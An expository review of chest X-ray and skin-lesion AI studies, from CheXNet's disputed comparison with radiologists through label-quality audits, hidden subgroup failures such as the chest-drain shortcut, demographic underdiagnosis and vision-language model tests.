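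Four Stanford radiologists, with 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience, independently labelled the images for all 14 findings. One specialized in chest imaging. They had no patient histories, earlier X-rays or side views, and were not told how common each disease was in the set.

Rajpurkar and colleagues listed these restrictions as limitations. They cited evidence that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need the side view, and that radiologists read less accurately without a patient's history. They therefore expected their results to be a conservative estimate of performance. But the restrictions affected the radiologists more, because they use histories and older images in their daily work, while the network had learned only from single frontal images.

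### Three versions of the comparison

The group published three versions of the paper within a few months, and the comparison with radiologists changed between them.

| | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | Majority vote of three radiologists | Majority vote of three radiologists | Each other rater in turn |
| Main result | AUC 0.788 | AUC 0.828 | F1 0.435, radiologists 0.387 |
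| Claim | Better sensitivity and specificity than the average radiologist | The same | Higher F1 than the average radiologist |
| Separation of patients | Random split, patients not mentioned | No patient in more than one part | No patient in more than one part |

In the first two versions, the group scored each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three, and scored CheXNet against the majority vote of each of the four possible groups of three. The points for each radiologist and for their average lay below CheXNet's ROC curve. The headline claim of Kubota's announcement was that the software was better than radiologists at diagnosing pneumonia. Further down, the announcement explained that this meant CheXNet agreed with a majority vote more often than the individual radiologists did.

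The random split in the first version raised a doubt about leakage. ChestX-ray14 has an average of 3.6 images per patient. If images of the same person are in both the training and test sets, a network can raise its score by recognising that person's ribs or pacemaker and repeating the label it learned. In the second version, the group stated that no patient was in more than one set. The AUC on the 420 images was higher in the second version, so leakage probably does not explain the original result, although the group may also have made other changes.

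Critics also objected to how the group scored the radiologists. Gichoya and Borstelmann report that the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner, who evaluated the paper independently, praised the Stanford group for patiently discussing its methods and for correcting a flaw that had biased the comparison against the radiologists. Gichoya and Borstelmann do not specify the flaw. The voting seems fair, because each group of three radiologists served as the reference once for the fourth radiologist and once for CheXNet. The flaw was most likely in the radiologists' average point, because the group had averaged their sensitivity and specificity separately, as in the skin cancer study. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer later included CheXNet among their examples of this practice.

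By the time of the journal club, the group had responded by replacing the comparison. In the third version, it treated CheXNet as one of five raters, calculated each rater's F1 score against each of the other four, and averaged the results. The team's project page, Stanford ML Group, gives CheXNet an F1 of 0.435 (95% confidence interval 0.387 to 0.481) and the radiologists an average of 0.387 (0.330 to 0.442). The published difference is 0.051 (0.005 to 0.084). The group called this difference statistically significant because the interval excludes zero, but the interval's lower end is very close to zero.

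The four radiologists' scores also varied widely. One scored 0.442, slightly above CheXNet, and the other three must have averaged about 0.37. The paper does not identify the chest specialist, but Gichoya and Borstelmann report that it was the reader with 0.442. If they are right, CheXNet did better than three general radiologists and about as well as the one specialist. Gichoya and Borstelmann drew much the same conclusion, which is reasonable, but one specialist is a very small sample.

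### What the F1 scores measure

F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). When two raters judge the same images, swapping which one counts as the truth turns false positives into false negatives and vice versa, so F1 stays the same. It measures the overlap between the raters' two lists of suspected pneumonias, and equals twice the number of images on both lists divided by the combined length of the lists.

The published averages are therefore enough to calculate how well the radiologists agreed with each other, a figure that the group did not report. CheXNet's 0.435 is its average overlap with the four radiologists. Each radiologist's score is an average of four overlaps, three with colleagues and one with CheXNet. If R is the average overlap between two radiologists, then

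0.387 = ¾ × R + ¼ × 0.435

which gives R ≈ 0.371. (This is a calculation from the rounded published figures. Gichoya and Borstelmann describe the scoring differently, with each radiologist scored only against the other three. In that case R would simply be 0.387.)

The radiologists agreed with each other rather poorly, and CheXNet agreed with them somewhat better. If two radiologists each flagged 60 of the 420 images as pneumonia, an F1 of 0.371 would mean they had flagged about 22 of the same images. If CheXNet and a radiologist each flagged 60, an F1 of 0.435 would mean they had about 26 in common. Someone who called all 420 X-rays pneumonia would score 0.25 against a list of 60.

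Better agreement with the radiologists does not establish better diagnosis. Suppose the four radiologists share a way of reading X-rays, but each also has personal quirks. Two radiologists then differ because of two sets of quirks, while software that has learned only the shared reading differs from each radiologist because of one set. The software will therefore agree with each of them better than they agree with each other. This would be true if the shared reading were right and CheXNet really were the better reader, but also if the shared reading were wrong, for instance if all four tended to mistake the fluid of heart failure for pneumonia. The F1 scores cannot distinguish these cases, because nobody checked what the patients had.

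F1 also depends on how readily a rater calls pneumonia, and the group did not state the operating threshold at which CheXNet scored 0.435. Averaging F1 scores therefore brings back part of the problem that the third version was meant to fix. If the three hypothetical doctors on one ROC curve, with specificities of 99%, 90% and 60%, read 420 X-rays, 60 of them with pneumonia, their F1 scores would be 0.75, 0.66 and 0.42, an average of 0.61. Software on the same curve, with its threshold chosen to maximise F1, would score 0.75. The Stanford radiologists did not know that F1 would be the measure, or how common pneumonia was in the set, so they could not adjust. If the group tuned CheXNet's threshold for F1, some of the software's lead came from the tuning. If it tuned the threshold on the 420 test images themselves, the advantage was larger still.

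The confidence interval is probably too narrow as well. The group calculated it by repeatedly resampling the 420 images, which accounts for chance in the choice of images but not in the choice of radiologists, which matters a great deal when there are only four. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer fitted a summary ROC curve to the four radiologists' results and found an AUC of 0.73, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.83. The radiologists' average point lay close to the curve, so averaging had understated their performance only slightly. The wide interval was the more serious problem, and Oakden-Rayner and Palmer judged the evidence for a real difference "not compelling".

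They compared the radiologists' AUC with 0.77 for CheXNet. That figure appears to come from a different test, of the 14-output version against software-extracted labels. On the 420 images, CheXNet's AUC was 0.788 in the first version of the paper and 0.828 in the second. Both values fall inside the radiologists' interval, so the correction would not change the conclusion.

### Pneumonia as a clinical diagnosis

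A better reference standard was hard to obtain because doctors cannot tell from an X-ray alone whether someone has pneumonia. Pneumonia is an infection of the lung, and doctors diagnose it from symptoms such as fever and cough, an examination, blood tests and often an X-ray. On the image, the infection appears as a pale patch where something has replaced the air in the lung. Gichoya and Borstelmann explain that pus, blood, other fluid and collapsed lung tissue can all look alike, so radiologists often describe the same patch in different words. A patient with a weak immune system can also have pneumonia and a normal X-ray, because the body does not produce the reaction that would show on the image.

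At the journal club, Oakden-Rayner asked whether the pneumonia labels in ChestX-ray14 referred to an appearance on the X-ray or an illness in the patient. The distinction also applies to the 420 test images, because the four radiologists who labeled them had no clinical information and could report only the appearance.

Much of the public argument was about the difference between detecting pneumonia on an X-ray and diagnosing it in a patient. On 17 November 2017, Andrew Ng, who led the Stanford group, announced the result on Twitter, asking "Should radiologists be worried about their jobs?" and writing that his group could now diagnose pneumonia better than radiologists. Practical Patient Care reported that radiologists replied that the diagnosis depends on much more than an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner thought the paper had been careful to claim only the detection of pneumonia on X-rays, and blamed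 the tweet and the journalists who repeated it. That is a little generous, since the paper's case for the software begins with the claim that chest X-rays are the best available method for diagnosing pneumonia.

Rajpurkar responded to criticism of the training labels by saying that the test labels were much more trustworthy, because Stanford radiologists had labelled the 420 test images by looking at them, whereas software had extracted the training labels from reports. His co-author Jeremy Irvin added that CheXNet was evidence that a network can learn useful patterns from faulty labels. Both points are sound, since CheXNet did agree with radiologists who had no part in its training labels, but neither addresses the objection that the radiologists themselves were guessing at an illness from one image.

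Irvin also described a more modest use for the software, sorting waiting patients so that doctors see the most likely pneumonia cases first. Sorting requires a good ranking, which AUC measures directly, but no threshold. The group had not tested whether earlier readings help patients.

### CheXNeXt, the 2018 follow-up

A year later, the group published a better comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) tested a successor called CheXNeXt against nine radiologists from three institutions. Six were fully qualified, with an average of 12 years of experience, and three were senior trainees. The reference standard no longer came from the radiologists being tested. Instead, three other radiologists, all chest specialists, labelled the 420 images, and their majority vote was taken as correct.

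CheXNeXt also used different software, averaging the outputs of ten DenseNet-121 networks and taking images of 512 × 512 pixels. The group trained it in two stages to cope with errors in the labels. It trained a first set of networks on the original labels, then used those networks to relabel the training images, adding a finding wherever they were confident enough but never removing one. The final ten networks trained on the new labels. This improved performance on 11 findings and worsened it on three. The group also reported choosing the operating thresholds by maximising F1 on images outside the test set.

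To compare CheXNeXt with the nine radiologists, the group estimated an ROC curve for the radiologists as a whole. CheXNeXt did better on one of the 14 findings and worse on three, and the difference on the other ten was not statistically significant. The table shows the four findings that differed significantly and two of the other ten.

| Finding | Radiologists' AUC | CheXNeXt's AUC | Difference (99.6% interval) |
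|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.823 | 0.851 | +0.028 (−0.087 to 0.125) |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.808 | 0.862 | +0.053 (0.003 to 0.101) |
| Enlarged heart | 0.888 | 0.831 | −0.057 (−0.113 to −0.007) |
| Emphysema | 0.911 | 0.704 | −0.208 (−0.508 to −0.003) |
| Hiatal hernia (stomach pushed up into the chest) | 0.985 | 0.851 | −0.133 (−0.236 to −0.055) |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 0.897 | 0.806 | −0.091 (−0.198 to 0.016) |

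The intervals are wider than the usual 95% intervals because the group tested 14 findings at once, which makes a difference more likely to appear by chance.

The new results did not confirm the claim that software outperforms radiologists on pneumonia. The new software scored slightly higher than the radiologists, but the confidence interval includes both clearly better and clearly worse performance. The paper also describes the software as "radiologist-level" on 11 findings, but for ten of them the test simply did not detect a difference. One of the ten is fibrosis, on which the software's AUC was 0.09 lower than the radiologists'.

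Rajpurkar and colleagues offered explanations for the worst results. Emphysema inflates both lungs evenly, which may be harder for the network to recognise than a patch in one place. Hiatal hernia was the rarest label in the training set.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer criticised the statistics of this study too. The method used to estimate the radiologists' ROC curve assumes that the curve is symmetrical, which they consider uncommon in practice, and the confidence intervals again ignore variation between readers. The Stanford group conceded that its estimated curve did not allow a perfect comparison, and published six other measures alongside AUC.

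One of those measures, sensitivity, can depend heavily on vocabulary. The qualified radiologists found 50% of the masses, while CheXNeXt found 75%. Radiologists call a small round spot a nodule and a larger one a mass, and the readers often chose "nodule" where the panel had chosen "mass". When the group merged the two labels, the radiologists' sensitivity was 67% and the software's 72%, so most of the gap came from word choice.

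CheXNeXt was clearly faster than the radiologists, labeling the 420 images in a minute and a half. The radiologists took an average of four hours, about 34 seconds per image.

The specialist panel made a fairer reference standard than the readers' own votes, but its members judged only the X-rays, without CT scans, laboratory results or tissue samples. All the images came from one institution, as the group acknowledged. The readers also had to mark every finding, whether or not it mattered for the patient, which radiologists don't do in practice. The group concluded, more cautiously than in the 2017 announcement, that the performance was comparable to that of practising radiologists and that any benefit to patients would depend on prospective tests in clinics.

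### Attempts to reproduce CheXNet

Other researchers can repeat only part of the 2017 work. They can train a similar network on ChestX-ray14, which is public, and score it against the software-extracted labels. Strick, Garcia Padilla and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-Source Reproduction and Enhancement of CheXNet for Chest X-ray Disease Classification*, followed the published method as closely as they could. Their network had an average AUC of 0.79 over the 14 findings, compared with 0.84 for the published figures. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.656, compared with the published 0.768. After changing the loss function and other training details, they raised the average to 0.85, but pneumonia only to 0.740.

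The average is in line with other attempts. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) reports 0.798 for a DenseNet-121 over three training runs, and cites two independent results of 0.805 and 0.807. These figures suggest that the published description leaves out something that mattered, or that the original test images were relatively easy. They do not prove that the 2017 scores were wrong, because the groups divided the collection differently and some divisions are harder than others.

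The 2017 paper gave no threshold, so Strick and colleagues assumed 0.5 for their copy. They had trained it without weights in the loss, so its outputs for a rare finding almost never reached 0.5, and its F1 for pneumonia was zero. Their improved network, with a separate threshold for each finding, scored 0.082. Neither score is comparable with CheXNet's 0.435, which was measured against a different reference standard on a test set with many more pneumonias.

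Nobody outside Stanford can repeat the half of the study that compares the detector with radiologists, because the group never released the radiologists' labels for the 420 images. In the 2018 paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues said they were withholding the test labels so that they could run a public contest in which others submit software for scoring. This keeps people from training on the answers, but it also means that only the original group has examined the data behind the F1 scores of 0.435 and 0.387 and the agreement between radiologists that they imply.

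## Errors in the labels and failures hidden in subgroups

Since 2017, researchers outside the Stanford group have re-read samples of the ChestX-ray14 images and compared how networks like Stanford's two perform on different types of cases and patients.

### From a report to a label

In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) describe the first version of the collection, which had 108,948 X-rays and labels for eight findings. They searched the archive of the National Institutes of Health hospital for reports that mentioned any of the eight, then used two programs to find disease names in the reports. Radiologists often mention a disease only to rule it out, so the group also wrote rules based on sentence grammar to discard negated or uncertain mentions. For example, in the phrase "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", the software has to apply "clear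 of" to all three conditions. They labelled an image "normal" if no disease mentions remained in its report.

The group had no hand-made labels for its own reports, so it tested the software on reports from an Indiana collection that people had already annotated. The software found 91% of the labels it should have found, and 90% of the labels it assigned were right. It did worse on some findings. Only 66% of its pneumonia labels were right, in a test with just 40 pneumonia reports, and it found only 40% of the reported masses. The test measured only how well the software reads reports, not whether the X-rays show the findings.

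Oakden-Rayner (2019) explains in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* that radiologists write reports for other doctors and leave out findings those doctors already know about or don't need. A report may state only that nothing has changed since the previous X-ray. Such reports are probably common in ChestX-ray14, because 84% of its images belong to patients with more than one X-ray, and 18 patients have more than 100 each. Reports can also reflect the patient's history, since a radiologist who knows the patient has a fever is more likely to call a pale patch pneumonia. Even software that extracted every diagnosis from the reports perfectly would therefore produce some labels that don't match the images.

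### Re-reading the images

Oakden-Rayner re-read about 700 images from ChestX-ray14, 50 for each finding. He checked only whether each image showed the finding on its label, which gives the labels' positive predictive value (PPV). He used two rules, a generous one that accepted a label if the finding was at all plausible and a clinical one closer to what he would report in practice.

| Label | PPV documented by Wang and colleagues | Re-read, generous rule | Re-read, clinical rule |
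|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Nodule | 96% | 76% | 64% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |
| Mass | 75% | 64% | 46% |
| Infiltration | 74% | 66% | 36% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Emphysema | not tested | 14% | 10% |

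Even under the generous rule, six of the nine labels with a documented value fell short of it by 11 to 30 percentage points. Pneumonia fell short by only six points, and with 50 images the true figure could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. The audit therefore doesn't show that the pneumonia label was worse than documented, though the label was poor in both tests.

One radiologist did the audit, using images with far fewer shades of grey than a hospital screen shows, and he often could not see anything behind the heart. He also could not estimate how many findings the labels missed, because he checked each image only for the findings its labels listed.

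The emphysema label had the worst errors. Radiologists use "emphysema" for a lung disease and also for air trapped under the skin ("subcutaneous emphysema"). The software did not distinguish between the two, and 86% of the images labeled emphysema showed air under the skin.

ChestX-ray14 also treats pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration as three separate findings, although doctors can rarely tell them apart on an X-ray without clinical information. Oakden-Rayner found no pattern in which images got which label and concluded that the differences might be mostly arbitrary. Wang and colleagues had already noted that infiltration often appears with atelectasis and effusion. About two-thirds of the pneumonia images in the first version of their dataset had at least one other label.

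Labels that doctors assign directly are better, but they also have problems. Oakden-Rayner also re-read 714 studies from MURA, a Stanford collection of arm and hand X-rays that radiologists had marked "normal" or "abnormal" during their usual work. The radiologists had marked 92% of the fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of the cases with worn joints. Members of the Stanford team told Oakden-Rayner that many radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age.

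### Wrong labels in training and in testing

The usual defence of such labels is that neural networks tolerate errors in training data, as CheXNet's co-author Jeremy Irvin argued. For random errors the mathematics supports him. Suppose the software drops the label from a share a of the X-rays that show a disease and adds it to a share b of those that don't, regardless of anything else in the image. An ideally trained network outputs the chance that an image carries the label. If the chance that the image really shows the disease is p, that output is

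(1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)p

This still rises with p as long as a + b is less than 1, so the network ranks the images in the right order even though its probabilities are wrong.

Oakden-Rayner notes that on the Stanford group's 420 images, the original labels had an F1 score of only 0.288 against the radiologists' readings. CheXNet scored 0.435, so it apparently agreed with the radiologists better than the kind of labels it was trained on did.

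The defence fails when the errors follow a pattern, because a network can learn the pattern. It also does not extend to the test. Let A be a detector's true AUC and let NPV be the share of unlabelled images that really lack the finding. AUC compares a random labelled image with a random unlabelled one. If both labels are right, the detector ranks the pair correctly with probability A. If both are wrong, that probability is 1 − A, and if only one is wrong, the two images are of the same kind and the detector is right half the time. Adding these up gives

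measured AUC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(PPV + NPV − 1)

Against labels with a PPV of 60% and an NPV of 99%, a perfect pneumonia detector would have an AUC of only 0.80. CheXNet's 0.768 on the mined labels could therefore come from a very good detector tested on labels with random errors, or from a weaker one that had also learned the labels' mistakes. Oakden-Rayner calls this kind of problem a silent failure, because the results look fine as long as the test labels share the faults of the training labels.

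For emphysema, where the labels had a PPV of 14%, the formula gives even a perfect detector of the lung disease a maximum score of about 0.57, or 0.63 if the audit's sample happened to make the labels look worse than they were. CheXNet scored 0.94, so it must have learned mainly to recognise something else that went with the label, most likely the air under the skin. Wrong training labels may also explain why CheXNeXt scored only 0.704 for emphysema against the chest specialists' labels.

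### Better labels from panels

One remedy is to have experts relabel a smaller set of images for testing. *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (Steiner and Shetty, 2019) describes how Google Health did this for 4,374 ChestX-ray14 images and published the labels. Three radiologists reviewed each image and settled disagreements in an anonymous online discussion, so that seniority would not decide the outcome. This often preserved a difficult finding that only one radiologist had spotted and that a majority vote would have discarded. The group chose to label four findings that a radiologist can judge without clinical information. One was a broad class of "airspace opacities", which avoids the arbitrary line between pneumonia and conditions that look like it.

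Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, compared the original labels with several later sets. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The original labels agreed at best moderately with three sets of labels from expert readers, and hardly at all for pneumonia, consolidation, emphysema and fibrosis. They agreed well with only one other set, images on which a radiologist had drawn boxes around findings. This is weak evidence that the labels were accurate, because Wang and colleagues had told the radiologist which disease to mark on each image.

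Newer collections have similar problems. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) asked two radiologists to re-read 120 images from each of two collections, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital and CheXpert from Stanford. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in either set. For pneumonia, agreement ranged from 15% to 45%. Overall agreement was low partly because the researchers had renamed the collections' "lung lesion" label "lung cancer", a much stronger claim, and agreement on that class was 15% to 40%. Without that class, agreement would still be only 52% to 65%. The two radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images, so some apparent labelling errors reflect real uncertainty about what the images show.

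Rafferty and colleagues then went back to the written reports. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist had rejected the label on 70 images, and for 64 of them the report supported the radiologist. They blame the software that extracts the labels. In one example, a patient with lymphoma had an X-ray "to evaluate for pneumonia". The report described no sign of pneumonia, but the image still got a pneumonia label.

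Oakden-Rayner had blamed the reports instead, reasoning that the errors must arise between the image and the report because the software had done well in Wang and colleagues' test. But that test used another hospital's reports, so it is weak evidence about extraction at the National Institutes of Health. The original ChestX-ray14 reports are not public, so outsiders cannot settle which explanation matters more there. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that such labels are good enough for large-scale training but not as a clinical reference standard. This conclusion fits both the mathematics and the audits.

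### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Even when the labels are correct, a model's good average performance on a class can hide poor performance on a distinct subgroup within it. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their main example is pneumothorax, which can be fatal if untreated.

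The group took a public reproduction of CheXNet and looked through its errors. Many of the collapsed lungs that it missed had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then marked which pneumothorax images in the test set contained a drain, and the group calculated the AUC for each kind:

- all pneumothorax images: 0.87
- images with a drain: 0.94
- images without a drain: 0.77

About 80% of the collapsed-lung cases had a drain, so doctors had already found and treated them. In the audit, many of these images showed no other sign of a collapsed lung. The drain is a shortcut, like a ruler beside a mole or a hospital's marker, because it appears with the disease in the training images but is not part of it. A hospital would want the software for the other 20%, where nobody has yet noticed the problem.

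The published AUCs are slightly inconsistent. If all three came from the same test images, the overall AUC would be the average of the two subgroup AUCs weighted by the subgroups' shares, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. They probably came from different sets of images.

The score of 0.77 is also hard to interpret because, in the audit, only 60% of the drain-free images labeled as pneumothorax visibly showed one. If the test used those labels, as it appears to have done, a perfect detector would score only about 0.80 on this subgroup. Some of the network's apparent misses may therefore be labeling errors. Either way, the overall AUC of 0.87 does not show that the network finds untreated collapsed lungs.

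### Three ways to look for subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three methods, which differ in who has to think of the subgroup.

In schema completion, experts list the important subgroups beforehand and label them in the test set, so the method finds failures only in the subgroups they list. The group tried this on a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. The test set had only 38 subtle fractures, of which the network missed four, but the group found the difference statistically significant. On MURA, a network with an overall AUC of 0.91 scored 0.98 on images with metal implants and 0.76 on worn joints.

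In error auditing, an expert looks through the software's mistakes for something they have in common, which is how researchers discovered the problem with chest drains. Labeling only the subgroups that look suspicious saves work, but a rare and dangerous subgroup may produce too few errors for anyone to see a pattern.

The third method uses an algorithm to search for the subgroups. The researchers took the values that a network calculates for each image just before its final output, and used a standard clustering program to group images with similar values. Among the pneumothorax images, drains were present in 17% of the cluster with many errors and 84% of the cluster with few errors. On MURA, the clusters did not separate the subgroups usefully.

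*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026), from the medical imaging company AZmed, grouped X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail each contained. Errors were concentrated in some of the groups, including groups with no obvious visual differences. Hospitals can use this method to identify images on which software is unreliable, but an expert still has to examine them to find out what those patients have in common.

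Checking for drains need not take much expert time. Two of Cheplygina's co-authors, neither with a medical background, studied guidelines and marked drains on more than 3,500 ChestX-ray14 images. Software trained on their marks reached an AUC of about 0.9 when tested against a radiologist's marks.

### Skin tone

Subgroups can also be groups of patients, such as people with dark skin. In *Design AI so that it's fair* (Zou and Schiebinger, 2018), a comment article in Nature, James Zou and Londa Schiebinger of Stanford wrote that fewer than 5% of the images in Esteva and colleagues' 2017 skin study showed dark-skinned people and that nobody had tested the classifier on such patients. They did not explain how they had counted the images.

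*Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test, with results by skin tone for 440 images of biopsied lesions. It is an earlier version of the study by the researchers who built DeepDerm, the imitation of the 2017 classifier. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (the lightest skin) to type VI (the darkest), and compared patients of types I and II with those of types V and VI. They tested DeepDerm, ModelDerm (a published program), and a network trained on HAM10000, a public set of dermoscopy images.

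| AUC | All diseases, light skin | All diseases, dark skin | Common diseases, light skin | Common diseases, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

All three programs did badly on all skin tones, and worse on dark skin when the test included uncommon diseases. The confidence intervals are wide, and DeepDerm's intervals for light and dark skin overlap. The gap in sensitivity is much clearer. At the threshold chosen on its original test images, DeepDerm caught 69% of the cancers on light skin (34 of 49) and 23% on dark skin (11 of 48). ModelDerm caught 41% on light skin and 12% on dark skin. The HAM10000 network caught only 4% overall, because its threshold did not suit the new images.

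ModelDerm's gap in AUC disappeared for common diseases. Daneshjou and colleagues point out that ModelDerm was trained on images of white and Asian patients, while the other two programs were trained mostly on images of white patients. This may explain the difference, but three programs are too few to establish the cause.

The group also retrained DeepDerm with three methods designed to make a network perform equally well across groups. None narrowed the gap significantly. The training images had no skin-tone labels, so the methods balanced performance across the five image sources instead, in the hope that skin tone varied between them. The result is therefore little evidence of how the methods would perform with skin-tone labels. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, later fine-tuning on diverse images did reduce the gap.

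Later reviews suggest that the gap persists. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled earlier studies and found an AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* reports that HAM10000 and the ISIC archive, on which most current software relies, still contain few images of dark skin. The Fitzpatrick scale used to measure skin colour is also disputed because, as *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes, it was not designed as a general measure of skin colour.

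### Who gets a false all-clear

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known evidence for chest X-rays. The group trained the same type of network as CheXNet on ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR separately, and on all three combined (707,626 images). It then measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a disease label whom the network marked as having no finding. If a hospital used such software to decide whom a doctor sees first, these patients would go to the back of the queue.

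In MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the three with data on race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. In ChestX-ray14, the rate was highest for men and patients over 80. But the test set included very few patients over 80, and the hospital that supplied the data admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying.

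One objection to such comparisons is that groups differ in how common and how advanced their diseases are, which alone can produce a gap in performance. In an example from Steiner and Shetty, the same radiologists caught 79% of the collapsed lungs in the ChestX-ray14 images but only 52% in images from an Indian hospital network, presumably because the second set contained harder cases and not because the radiologists were biased against patients in India.

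Differences in prevalence can have a similar effect. Take hypothetical software that ranks patients equally well in two groups (an AUC of 0.92 in each), outputs accurate probabilities and flags everyone above 30%. Half of one group is sick and a fifth of the other. If the scores follow ordinary bell curves, the results are:

| | Half are sick | A fifth are sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients missed | 8% | 23% |
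| Healthy patients flagged | 28% | 10% |

When a model's probabilities are accurate and one threshold is used for everyone, the group with less disease tends to have a higher rate of missed cases and a lower rate of false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this pattern in their data and took it as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, reasoning that random errors would raise both rates. The pattern does rule out random error alone, but it doesn't rule out accurate probabilities with a single threshold.

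Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reply to the prevalence objection on ethical grounds. A sick patient whom the software sends home is worse off however rare the disease is in her group, so equal rates of missed cases are still desirable. That is a fair point about harm, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the software ranks patients in one group badly, it needs better data. If the threshold is the problem, setting a different one for each group could equalise the rates of missed cases, but some groups would have more false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that this is practical, because many groups are small and self-reported race has no sharp boundaries. They also note that when disease rates differ, no imperfect classifier can equalise missed cases, false alarms and predictive values at the same time.

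Some evidence suggests that case mix is not the whole explanation. In *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020), the gaps in sensitivity were not significantly correlated with each group's share of the disease, though some groups may have had milder disease. In the skin-tone study, Daneshjou and colleagues addressed case mix more directly. They tried to match each lesion on dark skin with one on light skin that had the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and similar age. When no exact match existed, they used a similar diagnosis, which kept the ratio of cancers to harmless growths the same. A different mix of diagnoses is therefore unlikely to explain why DeepDerm detected three times as many cancers on light skin.

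Newer results on X-rays are mixed. Rafferty and colleagues found that the age group with the fewest patients had the lowest AUC in each of three collections. That group was people under 40 in CheXpert and in the Spanish collection PadChest, and people over 65 in ChestX-ray14. They attribute the gaps between groups to under-representation. That fits the age results, but the network also did worse on women than men in all three collections, and women are the majority in PadChest. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that one newer model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20%.

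### Vision-language models

That model is a vision-language model, a type that has become common since the Stanford studies. These models take an image together with text, and many can answer a question about an X-ray in ordinary sentences. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested five open models on 6,048 questions, each asking whether a ChestX-ray14 image showed a certain finding. They used the same number of images for every combination of sex, age band, finding and correct answer, so that differences in the mix of these could not produce a gap between groups. They found no significant difference in performance by sex or age, and calculated that they would probably have detected a gap of about five points. They did not match images for disease severity and had no data on race.

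Detection rates differed greatly between diagnoses. The table shows, for each finding, the share of 432 positive images that four of the models caught. The fifth model, MedVLM-R1, answered "no" to almost everything.

| | MedGemma | Lingshu | HuatuoGPT-Vision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (chance is 50%) | 70% | 62% | 53% | 52% |
| Atelectasis | 95% | 63% | 48% | 2% |
| Infiltration | 60% | 59% | 64% | 40% |
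| Enlarged heart | 74% | 51% | 12% | 29% |
| Pleural effusion | 79% | 70% | 1% | 0% |
| Mass | 46% | 62% | 1% | 3% |
| Nodule | 43% | 54% | 0% | 1% |
| Pneumothorax | 38% | 67% | 0% | 0% |

HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL detected no collapsed lungs, but their low averages, such as 53% on yes-or-no questions, would already have given a buyer reason to avoid them. MedGemma's average was more misleading. It had the highest accuracy of the five models, yet it missed most collapsed lungs. It caught 95% of atelectasis cases, partly because it also flagged 68% of the images without atelectasis.

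To check whether the test itself caused the failure to detect pneumothorax, Kale and Bajwa tried four wordings of the question, full-size images, and images with no other finding. Qwen2.5-VL detected no cases in any condition, and a version about ten times larger detected 19 of 432. Since many ChestX-ray14 patients already had a drain, they also used a set where radiologists outlined each pneumothorax by hand. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL again detected none of 432, including the 144 largest, while Lingshu detected 86% and MedGemma 47%. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision both started from Qwen2.5-VL and had further medical training, so such training can remove the failure but doesn't always do so.

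These are small, freely available models, and their results cannot be generalized to the leading commercial systems. Their written answers add a risk that CheXNet did not have. CheXNet gave a number and a heatmap, but the failing models described well-expanded lungs in images of collapsed ones, using plausible sentences that showed no doubt. A doctor could not spot the error from the text alone.

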